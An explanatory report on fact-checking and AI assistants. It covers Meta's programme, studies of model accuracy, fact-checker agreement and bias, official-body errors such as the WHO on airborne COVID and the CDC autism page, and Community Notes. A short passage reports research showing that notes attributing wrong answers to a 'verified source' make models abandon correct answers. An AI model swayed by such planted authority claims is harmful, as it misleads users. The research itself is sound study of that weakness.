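A developer who requires a higher similarity score will get fewer false matches but miss more paraphrases. It is safer to retrieve several candidates and use a model to check whether each one's verdict would settle the user's question. If none would, the assistant should say that it found no fact-check and look at other evidence. It shouldn't take the absence of a fact-check as a sign that the claim is true.

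### Meta's programme and what remains of it

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has been the largest user of fact-checks. Facebook started its fact-checking programme in December 2016, after false stories had spread widely on the site during the US presidential election. Its partners had to follow the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an association of fact-checkers. According to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the code requires them to disclose their methods, funding and ownership, and to document each check well enough for others to repeat it.

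Facebook paid its fact-checking partners and gave them a queue of suspicious posts, from which the partners chose what to check. When a partner rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In 2017 the company told partners that a false rating cut a story's later views by 80%. It also admitted that a rating commonly took more than three days, so a fast-moving story could reach much of its audience before it was rated.

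Software then looked for copies of the rated posts. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million COVID-19 posts based on some 4,000 articles by partners, or roughly 10,000 posts per article. Matching on that scale makes a small number of fact-checkers very influential, and it spreads wrong verdicts and bad matches as widely as correct ones.

Facebook's fact-checking partners could not delete posts. When Facebook removed posts claiming the COVID-19 virus was man-made, for example, it was enforcing its own rule. Partners could rate a rumour about a senator, but they could not rate the senator's reply because Meta exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking.

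On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the programme in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" (UTS, 2025) and had destroyed more trust than they created. That April, Meta stopped adding their labels there and began showing Community Notes. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found a note on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since then.

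Meta's fact-checking programme was still running outside the US in September 2026. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* reports that it covered more than 100 countries, including Poland. But that month Meta started testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, without yet showing the notes to the public. According to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), Meta plans to start "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" once the notes work well. Meta gave no date. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that the test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region.

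### What AI developers use

AI companies have not built anything comparable. In the IFCN's survey, only 2.9% of organisations, or about four, said they had signed an agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. The better-known deals are for news. Meta agreed in 2024 to use Reuters stories in its chatbot, as Fischer (2024) reported in *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters*. Maginative's *Mistral and AFP Partner to Bring Reliable News to Le Chat Responses* describes similar deals between Mistral and AFP and between Google and the Associated Press. These agencies also publish fact-checks, but licensing their news is not the same as licensing a database of claims and verdicts.

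Developers have little need to pay for fact-checks, since 96.4% of the surveyed organisations don't put them behind a paywall and 62.8% don't block AI companies' crawlers. This access may not last, because users who get a verdict from an assistant have less reason to visit the fact-checker's site. Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, complained in a June 2026 speech that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Fact-checkers are already covering fewer subjects, and the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% in 2024 to 56% in 2025.

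Sixty fact-checking organisations worked together to create the Global Fact-Check Chatbot, which RoundCheck says is meant to spread their findings in several languages.

### How assistants perform with and without fact-checks

DeVerna and colleagues used their database to test 15 models on more than 6,000 of PolitiFact's claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or say that they lacked information. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each rating and averaged the six, so rare ratings counted as much as common ones. If PolitiFact had rated 30% of the claims "False", a model that always answered "False" would score 0.08.

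Without search or summaries, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by 233% on average, and the best model reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right summary and copying its verdict. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether models can judge a claim from the evidence, and a model would have lost points for disagreeing with PolitiFact even if it had good reason to.

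Web search helped some models a lot. GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with it, though it linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers. Adding the summaries raised its score by another 0.16. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never gave links. The models tested seem to have had more trouble finding the right article than understanding it. They all date from early 2025 or before, and current assistants probably search better.

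Assistants that search the web can also cite unreliable sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics.

Assistants make more errors about a claim before anyone has published a fact-check of it. From February 2026, the British charity Full Fact questioned three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT shortly before publishing its articles and again afterwards. In five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and 6 from after. For example, several models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real, and all of them corrected themselves after the article was published. But two Gemini models still described a fake image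 of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as genuine. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact didn't report how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, but other news coverage could explain some of the improvement. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI made a similar complaint and added that Full Fact had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves.

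### Whether fact-checkers agree

If two competent fact-checkers often disagreed about the same claim, an assistant would have little reason to defer to either. Studies of this seem to conflict. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both outlets had checked only about one statement in ten. On those, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

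κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For instance, if two outlets gave the same rating 65% of the time and would do so 27% of the time by chance alone, kappa would be 0.38 / 0.73 = 0.52. Most researchers would consider that too low for coding data. The outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but often disagreed about statements in between.

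Lee and colleagues found much closer agreement in 2023. They collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checker, and found 749 claims that both had checked. About 70% of the verdicts matched. After the researchers allowed for the sites' different scales and other minor differences in rating, only one real conflict remained.

The two studies' results can be reconciled. Lim examined politicians' statements, which are often deliberately half true, whereas Snopes mostly checks rumours and hoaxes, which tend to be plainly false. Lee and colleagues also disregarded small differences of the kind that lowered Lim's figure. An assistant can therefore largely trust a verdict that a photograph is fake, but it should give little weight to the difference between "Half True" and "Mostly False".

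### What corrections do to readers

Corrections generally reduce false beliefs among the people who read them. In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments on 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants read a false claim, some read the claim and then the fact-check, and some read neither. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Reading the false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. According to *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, there is minimal evidence for earlier researchers' worry that corrections might backfire and strengthen the false belief.

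Fact-checks may also lead people to doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checking and other strategies on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. An assistant that attaches warnings to everything could make its users less gullible but also worse informed.

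An AI system's own fact-checks can help readers less than fact-checks written by people. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, had ChatGPT judge 40 political headlines, half of them true, and showed its judgements to some of their American participants. Fact-checks written by people significantly improved participants' discernment, which is how much more they believed true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not, even though it correctly identified 90% of the false headlines.

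ChatGPT had trouble mainly with the true headlines. It called only 15% of them true, was unsure about 65% and called 20% false. Participants believed a true headline less when ChatGPT had labelled it false. They also believed false headlines more when it was unsure, although it was unsure about only two. This was an early model without web search, and a current assistant would probably make fewer such mistakes. But participants seem to have trusted it even when it was wrong, and a better model doesn't remove that risk.

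### The charge of bias

Critics, especially conservatives, say that fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly. In 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted a year of PolitiFact's ratings and found that it had checked about as many statements by Republican politicians as by Democratic ones, but had rated 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones "False" or "Pants on Fire". Bill Adair, who then ran PolitiFact, replied that its staff were journalists who picked claims by news judgement and were not trying to draw a representative sample.

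That reply supports the individual verdicts, but it also means the totals can't be used to compare parties. Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a fact-checker examines 40 from each. If 30 of the 40 from one party are false and 15 of the 40 from the other, the published rates of false claims are 75% and 38%, even though the parties are equally honest and every verdict is right. Ostermeier's figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the parties or harsher ratings for Republicans. An assistant can use a correct verdict regardless of why the fact-checker picked the claim, but it should not add up verdicts to judge which party lies more.

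Critics also object to how fact-checkers word their verdicts. PolitiFact gave a "Mostly False" rating to former vice president Mike Pence's claim that American abortion law was "more aligned with China and North Korea" than with Western European countries. A reporter can look up what each country's law permits, but whether two laws are "aligned" depends on which parts are compared. Lim's results suggest that fact-checkers' ratings are least dependable for such statements. The near-total agreement that Lee and colleagues found is some evidence against arbitrary verdicts, though two outlets with the same political leaning could agree and both be unfair. An assistant can largely avoid the problem by leaving out the rating and telling the user which part of the claim is wrong.

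DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with search mostly cited sources with left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They measured a site's leaning by the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it, so the result doesn't show whether the sources' verdicts are slanted. Citing these sources could still make conservative users trust an assistant less.

The other complaint is about funding. Among organisations in the IFCN's survey, Meta supplied an average of 34% of revenue in 2025, down from 46% the year before, and 57% of organisations got at least half their income from one source. A fact-checker in that position might hesitate to criticise its funder. The IFCN replies that its code requires fact-checkers to disclose their funders and show their evidence, so that anyone can check their verdicts for bias. Holan says fact-checkers have faced accusations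 of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan".

The survey provides weak evidence that payment affects which claims fact-checkers choose, though it can't show whether payment changes their verdicts. As Meta's share of revenue fell, the proportion of organisations focusing mostly on non-political online falsehoods dropped from 31% to 24%, and the proportion focusing mostly on politics rose from 11% to 19%. Meta's money may have drawn fact-checkers towards viral posts and away from politicians, whose own posts Meta exempted from fact-checking. Elections or a change in who answered the survey could also explain the shift.

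Fact-checkers often rely on official bodies for evidence, and this matters more to an assistant than who funds the fact-checkers. Three fact-checks that cite the same health agency count as only one source, because they all repeat the agency's mistake if it is wrong.

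## Dealing with errors made by official bodies

An assistant that relies on an official body, directly or through fact-checkers who cite it, will repeat that body's mistakes. Critics add that this reliance makes the mistakes last longer. Their argument for entrenchment has four premises:

1. Official bodies sometimes make false or overconfident claims.
2. Assistants that defer to these bodies repeat the claims.
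3. The public then has more trouble finding the dissenters who are right.
4. The official body therefore corrects itself later than it otherwise would have.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, though people disagree about how often it happens. Researchers can test the second in a laboratory. The third and fourth depend on how official bodies change their minds, and the best evidence for that is past errors.

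### How often official claims are wrong

*A Decade of Reversal*, published in 2013 by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a medical practice that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. One reversed practice was putting stents into the heart arteries of patients with stable disease, which prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than drugs did.

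The 40% figure covers only the practices that were tested, so it is not an error rate for official claims in general. Researchers mostly run trials of practices that somebody doubts, and nobody runs one to see whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. A leading journal may also prefer surprising results. If doctors had 5,000 established practices at the time and all the untested ones were sound, 146 reversals would make an error rate of 2.9%. Many of the tested practices were habits that no official body had endorsed, and many official claims, such as a census count or the boiling point of a solvent, have nothing to do with treatment.

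The 40% figure is still useful for a narrower group of claims. If a user asks about an old treatment that has never been tested in a good trial and that some specialists question, an assistant should put much less weight on the fact that doctors commonly recommend it.

### Whether assistants repeat the errors

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions. When a note in the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", seven of the eight gave up between 45% and 88% of the answers they had otherwise got right. The models complied more often when the note described a more authoritative source.

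Developers already train models not to agree with users who are wrong, but that training may do little to stop models from deferring to sources that are wrong. In one study, researchers compared each model's internal activity with and without a source's endorsement and called the difference an "authority vector". Adding this vector could make the model abandon a right answer even when the prompt mentioned no source. Removing the pattern for sources had little effect on deference to users, and removing the pattern for users had little effect on deference to sources, so developers have to test for the two separately.

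These results support the second premise, but a one-line note about trivia is an extreme case. An official page gives reasons that a model can check. If the subject is famous, the model has also been trained on thousands of other pages about it, some of which may contradict the official one.

### The WHO and airborne COVID-19

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". In an attached graphic styled as a fact-check, it labeled the claim that the virus is airborne incorrect and said that the droplets people cough out are too heavy to hang in the air.

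The WHO had some evidence for this. In a scientific brief that week, it cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. But contact tracers mostly look for infections among people who were close to a patient, so they could easily have missed infections across a room. Eleven days before the post, a laboratory team had reported that the virus stayed infectious in fine airborne particles throughout a three-hour experiment. The day after the post, the *Los Angeles Times* described an outbreak at a choir rehearsal in Washington State. Investigators eventually counted 53 cases among the 61 people who attended.

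Anyone could also have checked the statement about heavy droplets. The speed at which a small droplet falls through still air is

speed = (density of water × gravity × diameter²) / (18 × viscosity of air)

The WHO classed particles wider than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets. By this formula, a 5-micrometre droplet takes about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres, and a 10-micrometre droplet takes about 8. Only much larger ones, around 100 micrometres, land within seconds. The 5-micrometre limit had been in hospital guidance for decades. In 2021 Katherine Randall and colleagues traced it to research on tuberculosis, where it is the size below which particles can reach deep into the lungs. Many guidelines gave the same number because it had been passed down from earlier guidance, so their errors were correlated.

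The WHO changed its position in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | A group of 36 specialists, led by the physicist Lidia Morawska, urges the WHO to consider airborne spread |
| July 6, 2020 | Morawska and Donald Milton publish an appeal with the support of 239 scientists |
| July 9, 2020 | The WHO concedes that it can't rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms |
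| April 30, 2021 | The WHO tells the public that people can catch the virus by inhaling it, including from further away in such rooms |
| December 23, 2021 | The WHO uses the word "airborne" for this on its public information page |

The WHO took 13 months to correct its error clearly in public, and almost 21 to use the word "airborne". Soumya Swaminathan, then its chief scientist, said in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread of COVID-19 much earlier.

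ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so AI assistants played no part in this, but social media companies deferred to the WHO. In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said the site would remove anything that went against WHO recommendations. As a policy, this fits the third premise, although the aerosol scientists could still publish in journals and newspapers covered their appeal widely.

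The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Morawska's group had put its case to the WHO directly in April, so unfamiliarity with the argument does not explain the organisation's slow response. But the WHO made its first concession three days after the public appeal. Publicity seems to have helped, and an assistant used by a billion people could have reduced that publicity by leaving the appeal out of its answers.

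In April 2020, an assistant could have told users, without contradicting the WHO outright, that the WHO considered close contact the main route of transmission, that early evidence made airborne transmission a real possibility, and that nobody had yet shown how often it happened. It could also have suggested opening a window, which would have done little harm even if the virus had turned out not to be airborne. The WHO's main mistake was to treat a lack of reports of airborne transmission as proof that it did not happen, and an assistant can notice this without expertise in aerosols.

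### Facebook and the "man-made" virus

On February 8, 2021, Facebook extended its list of false claims about COVID-19 that it would remove. The new entries included the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". Facebook said it had consulted the WHO and other health organisations.

At the time, most virologists who had written on the subject thought the virus came from animals. In March 2020, five scientists had argued in *Nature Medicine* that its genome showed no sign of deliberate manipulation. In February, a statement by 27 scientists in the *Lancet* had condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin. The statement was weaker evidence than it looked, because one of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal did not publish a full account of this interest until June 2021. Nobody outside China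 had been able to inspect the institute's records independently.

Public positions then changed quickly. On February 9 a joint WHO and Chinese team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". When the team's report came out on March 30, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the possibility needed further investigation. Eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* on May 14 that both a natural origin and an accident remained viable. On May 26 President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look into the question again, and on the same day Facebook stopped removing the claim, ending a ban that had lasted 107 days.

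Facebook's rule was stricter than its sources' statements. The WHO had said in 2020 that the available evidence pointed to an animal origin. A person can accept that and still think the question is open, but Facebook removed posts claiming the virus was man-made. An assistant can make the same mistake by restating "the evidence suggests an animal origin" as "the virus came from animals".

The wording of the ban also made it easy to confuse the claim that the virus was man-made with the claim that it leaked from a laboratory. Scientists could have collected a natural virus and accidentally let it escape. The evidence against engineering was always stronger than the evidence against an accident. If a user asks about a leak, an assistant does not answer the question by saying that experts have rejected the idea of a man-made virus.

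In September 2020 the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave a "Pants on Fire" rating to a claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists by then disputed some of what its sources had said. An assistant with an old copy of PolitiFact's database would still have the verdict but might not have the withdrawal.

Lifting the ban did not mean that the claim was true. The institutional error was overconfidence about an unsettled question. In January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory accident, with low confidence. That June a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out an accident without data that China had not shared.

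This case is the most direct support for the third premise, since Facebook was removing posts, but it supports the fourth much less. The scientists wrote to *Science* while the ban was in force, and the ban ended when the US government took up the question. Facebook deferred to authorities both when it imposed the ban and when it lifted it. Once an authority corrects an error, a system that follows it will spread the correction about as fast as it spread the error.

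### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In both COVID-19 cases the official position moved towards the evidence, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved away from it on vaccines and autism. In an earlier version of its page *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency told readers that studies had shown no link between the two. On November 19, 2025, it replaced that text with a version in which it calls the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

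The evidence had not changed in that direction. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, researchers in seven countries have done 40 high-quality studies of the question since 1998, with 5.6 million participants. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics called their conclusion "clear and unambiguous". Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long campaigned against vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered it himself.

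The new text is harder to dismiss than a plain falsehood, because several of its statements are accurate. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* supplies the missing context:

| What the CDC now argues | What is accurate | What the argument omits |
|---|---|---|
| No study shows that the vaccines given in the first year don't cause autism | In 2012 reviewers called the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a link | Researchers have tested the suspected causes that these vaccines share, such as aluminium, a mercury-based preservative and the number of antigens, and found no link |
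| The evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is only observational | It is | A randomised trial would mean withholding the vaccine from children |
| A Danish study found a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium | The figure appears in a supplement, for children born from 2007 to 2018 | The study's main analysis, of more than 1.2 million children, found no association |

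The Danish figure comes from a study whose secondary analyses covered more than 540 comparisons, according to the editor of the journal that published it. Even if aluminium had no effect, testing at the usual 5% threshold would be expected to give about 540 × 0.05 = 27 significant results by chance, and roughly half would point towards harm. Finding one such result is therefore not evidence that aluminium causes harm.

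The CDC's central argument also rests on a standard that no vaccine could meet. Studies can show that any effect must be very small, but not that it is exactly zero. The same standard would leave open whether infant car seats cause autism. Anders Hviid, who worked on the Danish study, called the CDC's reasoning a reversal of the burden of proof.

If a developer told its assistant in 2024 to follow the national health agency on vaccines, that instruction agreed with the expert consensus through November 18, 2025, but conflicted with it from the next day. The usual checks on a source don't help, because the CDC did write the page and publish it on its own website. For a few months, an assistant that had learned from the older text and couldn't search the web was probably more reliable on this question than one that could.

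Expert consensus should take precedence. An agency is worth following on vaccines mainly because its scientists read the research and report it, so its statements lose most of their value when those scientists are left out. The assistant can also ask what new evidence led to the change. The official reviews on the CDC's page date from 1991 to 2021, and the agency kept its old statement after all of them. The largest recent study the page discusses is the Danish one, and its main result is evidence against the new statement.

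Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the CDC rewrote a footnote to the page's heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism". The old footnote said the heading remained only because of an agreement with a senator, Bill Cassidy. The new one says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The rest of the page stayed the same and still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine in boys. The journal's publisher had retracted that study in May because of "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. An assistant that looks up the studies cited on an official page would quickly find the retraction.

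The question soon affected national policy. On August 10, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines, and he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. By then, Kennedy's own research programme had run for more than a year without producing evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*).

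Scientists disagree about how far one bad page should lower trust in the rest of the CDC's website. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the epidemiologist Maureen Durkin considers most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful, while the psychiatry professor David Mandell says that people can no longer trust what the agency tells the public. Durkin's view suits an assistant better, provided it keeps checking. The CDC still counts flu cases and describes the symptoms of measles, and a developer who blocked the whole site would lose much useful information. It makes more sense to give the agency less weight on subjects where political appointees have overruled its scientists, and to watch for signs that this is happening on other subjects.

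### What assistants told people afterwards

Many people are open to persuasion on whether vaccines cause autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) cites an April 2025 poll in which 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Fewer than 5% called it definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who believed such false claims were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccines for their children.

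No published audit seems to have measured how the CDC's change affected assistants, and the closest evidence is indirect. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four assistants 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026, four months after the change. Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%, with Copilot and DeepSeek in between. The assistants were evidently still reliable about vaccines in general, but without a matching test from before November 2025, nobody can tell whether the new page had made them less so.

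The US government also has its own assistant, America.gov, which has an obvious reason to rely on government pages. Céline Gounder, a doctor, tested it for CBS News with 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder reports that it got some right and some wrong.

Some tests use official advice as the answer key, so they would miss errors in that advice. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared 35 models' responses with all 142 recommendations that an official US panel on preventive care had published as of May 2025. This method is reasonable while the panel follows the evidence. If a tester used the CDC's current page on autism in the same way, assistants that kept to the expert consensus would lose marks.

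An assistant that answers correctly can still refer the user to a page that is wrong. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that chatbots often ended by telling users to confirm the information with a doctor or with trusted sources like the "CDC or WHO". A parent who checks an answer about autism with the CDC will find that the CDC contradicts the assistant, and may well believe the CDC.

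A direct audit would not be difficult. An auditor could ask each assistant about vaccines and autism with search turned off, then with the old page supplied, and then with the new one. Using the design of *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) would help explain the results. For 12 health claims, the paper varied the source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the WHO, independently of the quality of the evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. If an assistant's answer changed with the source but hardly at all with the evidence, the auditor would know that the assistant was deferring.

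### When it pays to depart from an authority

A simple calculation supports the defenders' track-record argument, even for an assistant that is quite good at spotting errors, although the CDC case makes departing from an authority look easy.

Suppose official bodies make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. An assistant that always follows them makes 50 errors. A second assistant, which uses its own judgement, spots 60% of the wrong claims, leaving 20 errors, but also rejects 5% of the 950 correct claims, adding 47.5. It makes about 68 errors in total, so its users would be better off with the first assistant. When it disagrees with an official body, it is right 30 times out of 77.5, or 39% of the time.

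In general, if *w* is the share of official claims that are wrong, *s* the share of those that the assistant spots and *f* the share of correct claims that it wrongly rejects, departing pays only when

*f* < *s* × *w* / (1 − *w*)

With the numbers above, this is 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2%. Current assistants may not be that careful, judging by how often they contradicted Cochrane reviews in Jung and colleagues' tests.

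The share of correct claims an assistant can acceptably reject depends heavily on how often the authority is wrong. For a body that errs in 1% of its claims, the limit is 0.6%. If 40% are wrong, as among the practices in Prasad's review, the limit rises to 40%. A general instruction to distrust authorities, like the one xAI gave Grok in 2025, does not account for this difference.

An assistant doesn't have to choose between always following and judging everything for itself. It can depart only when it has strong grounds, such as a retraction or a failed calculation. It will then miss most errors but seldom reject a correct claim:

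| Policy | Official errors it repeats | Correct claims it rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Depart freely (spots 60%, wrongly rejects 5%) | 20 | 47.5 | about 68 |
| Depart rarely (spots 20%, wrongly rejects 0.2%) | 40 | 1.9 | about 42 |

The rates in the last row are invented too, but they show why a demanding rule for departures can do better than either extreme.

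Critics reasonably object that this arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If repeating an official error did twice as much harm as rejecting a correct claim, the limit on false rejections would double to about 6.3%. But weighing errors by their harm can also favour deference. If an assistant wrongly tells parents that a vaccine is dangerous, a child may die of measles. A developer who thought such a mistake ten times worse than repeating an official error would have to keep false rejections below about 0.3%.

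The other objection is that the arithmetic leaves out how long errors last, which is the concern behind entrenchment. Suppose that deference makes each official error last longer, while the assistant's own errors last as long as official errors would without deference. The second assistant avoids 30 official errors and adds 47.5 of its own, so it does better only if deference makes official errors last more than 47.5 / 30 = 1.58 times as long. An error that would have taken eight months to correct would have to last almost 13 months. That is possible, but the two COVID-19 cases don't establish a delay of that size, and critics would need to show one before the fourth premise could justify departing freely.

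### Practical steps

A developer can reduce the harm from official errors without giving the assistant much freedom to overrule official bodies. The simplest way is to have the assistant date the official claims it reports. A reader in 2021 who saw "In March 2020 the WHO said that COVID-19 was not airborne" would have known to look for something newer. Dates matter most when research is moving quickly. They also help readers notice when an assistant learned an official position in training and doesn't know the body has since changed it.

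The assistant should also separate the evidence from the advice. On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. The request made sense during a shortage, but the claim that masks didn't protect the public had much weaker support. An assistant could have passed on the request, explained the reason for it and described what researchers did and didn't know about masks. If the shortage ended, the user would then know that the request no longer applied.

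Comparing the CDC's statements with those of independent bodies would have exposed its change within a day. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health all answer to the same health secretary, so their agreement on vaccines and autism may amount to one opinion. The American Academy of Pediatrics and foreign health agencies are better checks. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians already say they can no longer send families to the CDC for trusted information, and that some are writing their own.

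An assistant should mention serious dissent, judging seriousness more by the argument than by how many people signed it. Morawska and her colleagues had relevant expertise, identified a specific physical mistake and pointed to outbreaks that were hard to explain under the official account. The CDC's current page is official but offers no comparable argument. The assistant should still tell a parent who asks about autism that the CDC has changed its position, because the parent is likely to come across the page. It can add that the change did not follow from new research and that the large studies have found no link.

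Finally, the developer needs a way to revise answers when the evidence changes. Before the assistant relies on a study or fact-check, the developer should check whether it has been retracted or withdrawn. The developer should also rerun a set of test questions whenever a major health body rewrites a page. If the answers change, someone should find out whether new evidence or only new wording caused it. A developer who had done this on November 20, 2025, could have told the assistant that same week to stop treating the CDC's page as a summary of the research.

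## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes users write and rate the notes, and a bridging algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. Instead of counting votes, the algorithm rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Official bodies, publishers and fact-checkers have no special say. Twitter started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Its staff published the method in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), and X still uses the same basic formula.

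### From proposal to display

Suppose a supplement seller posts "Vitamin C prevents colds" on X. A user proposes a note saying that most people who take vitamin C every day catch about as many colds as people who don't, and links to the Cochrane review. To take part, she needs at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors must rate other people's notes for a while before writing their own. X had roughly 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, according to *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025). Approved AI programs can now propose notes too, but only people's ratings decide which notes appear.

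At first only other contributors see the note. They can rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0, and they can add reasons such as poor sourcing. X's *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab that shows contributors ten posts with notes awaiting ratings. The tab is meant to bring each note to people with different perspectives. But in the Birdwatch trial, most ratings came from contributors who came across a note during normal browsing, so contributors who followed the seller were more likely than others to rate a note on the seller's post.

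The note then has one of three statuses:

| Status | What it means | Who sees the note |
|---|---|---|
| Needs More Ratings | Too few people have rated it, or they don't agree | Contributors |
| Currently Rated Helpful | People who usually disagree find it helpful | Everyone, below the post |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | People who usually disagree find it unhelpful | Contributors |

In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings to reach Helpful status and 5 to reach Not Helpful, according to X's Community Notes team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). In June 2026, 54% of the notes marked Needs More Ratings had fewer than 10. An assistant that finds a note with this status shouldn't conclude that the crowd rejected it, because often very few people had rated it.

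Under rules that X documented in March 2025, every note that qualifies as Helpful waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, so that it can gather more ratings. The wait can last up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its Helpful status.

Contributors can keep rating a note after it appears, and the algorithm keeps updating its status. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes up to July 2024 and found that 30% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear than others. Being displayed seems to contribute to this. The number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared, and ratings became more favourable from people with views similar to the writer's and less favourable from people with opposing views.

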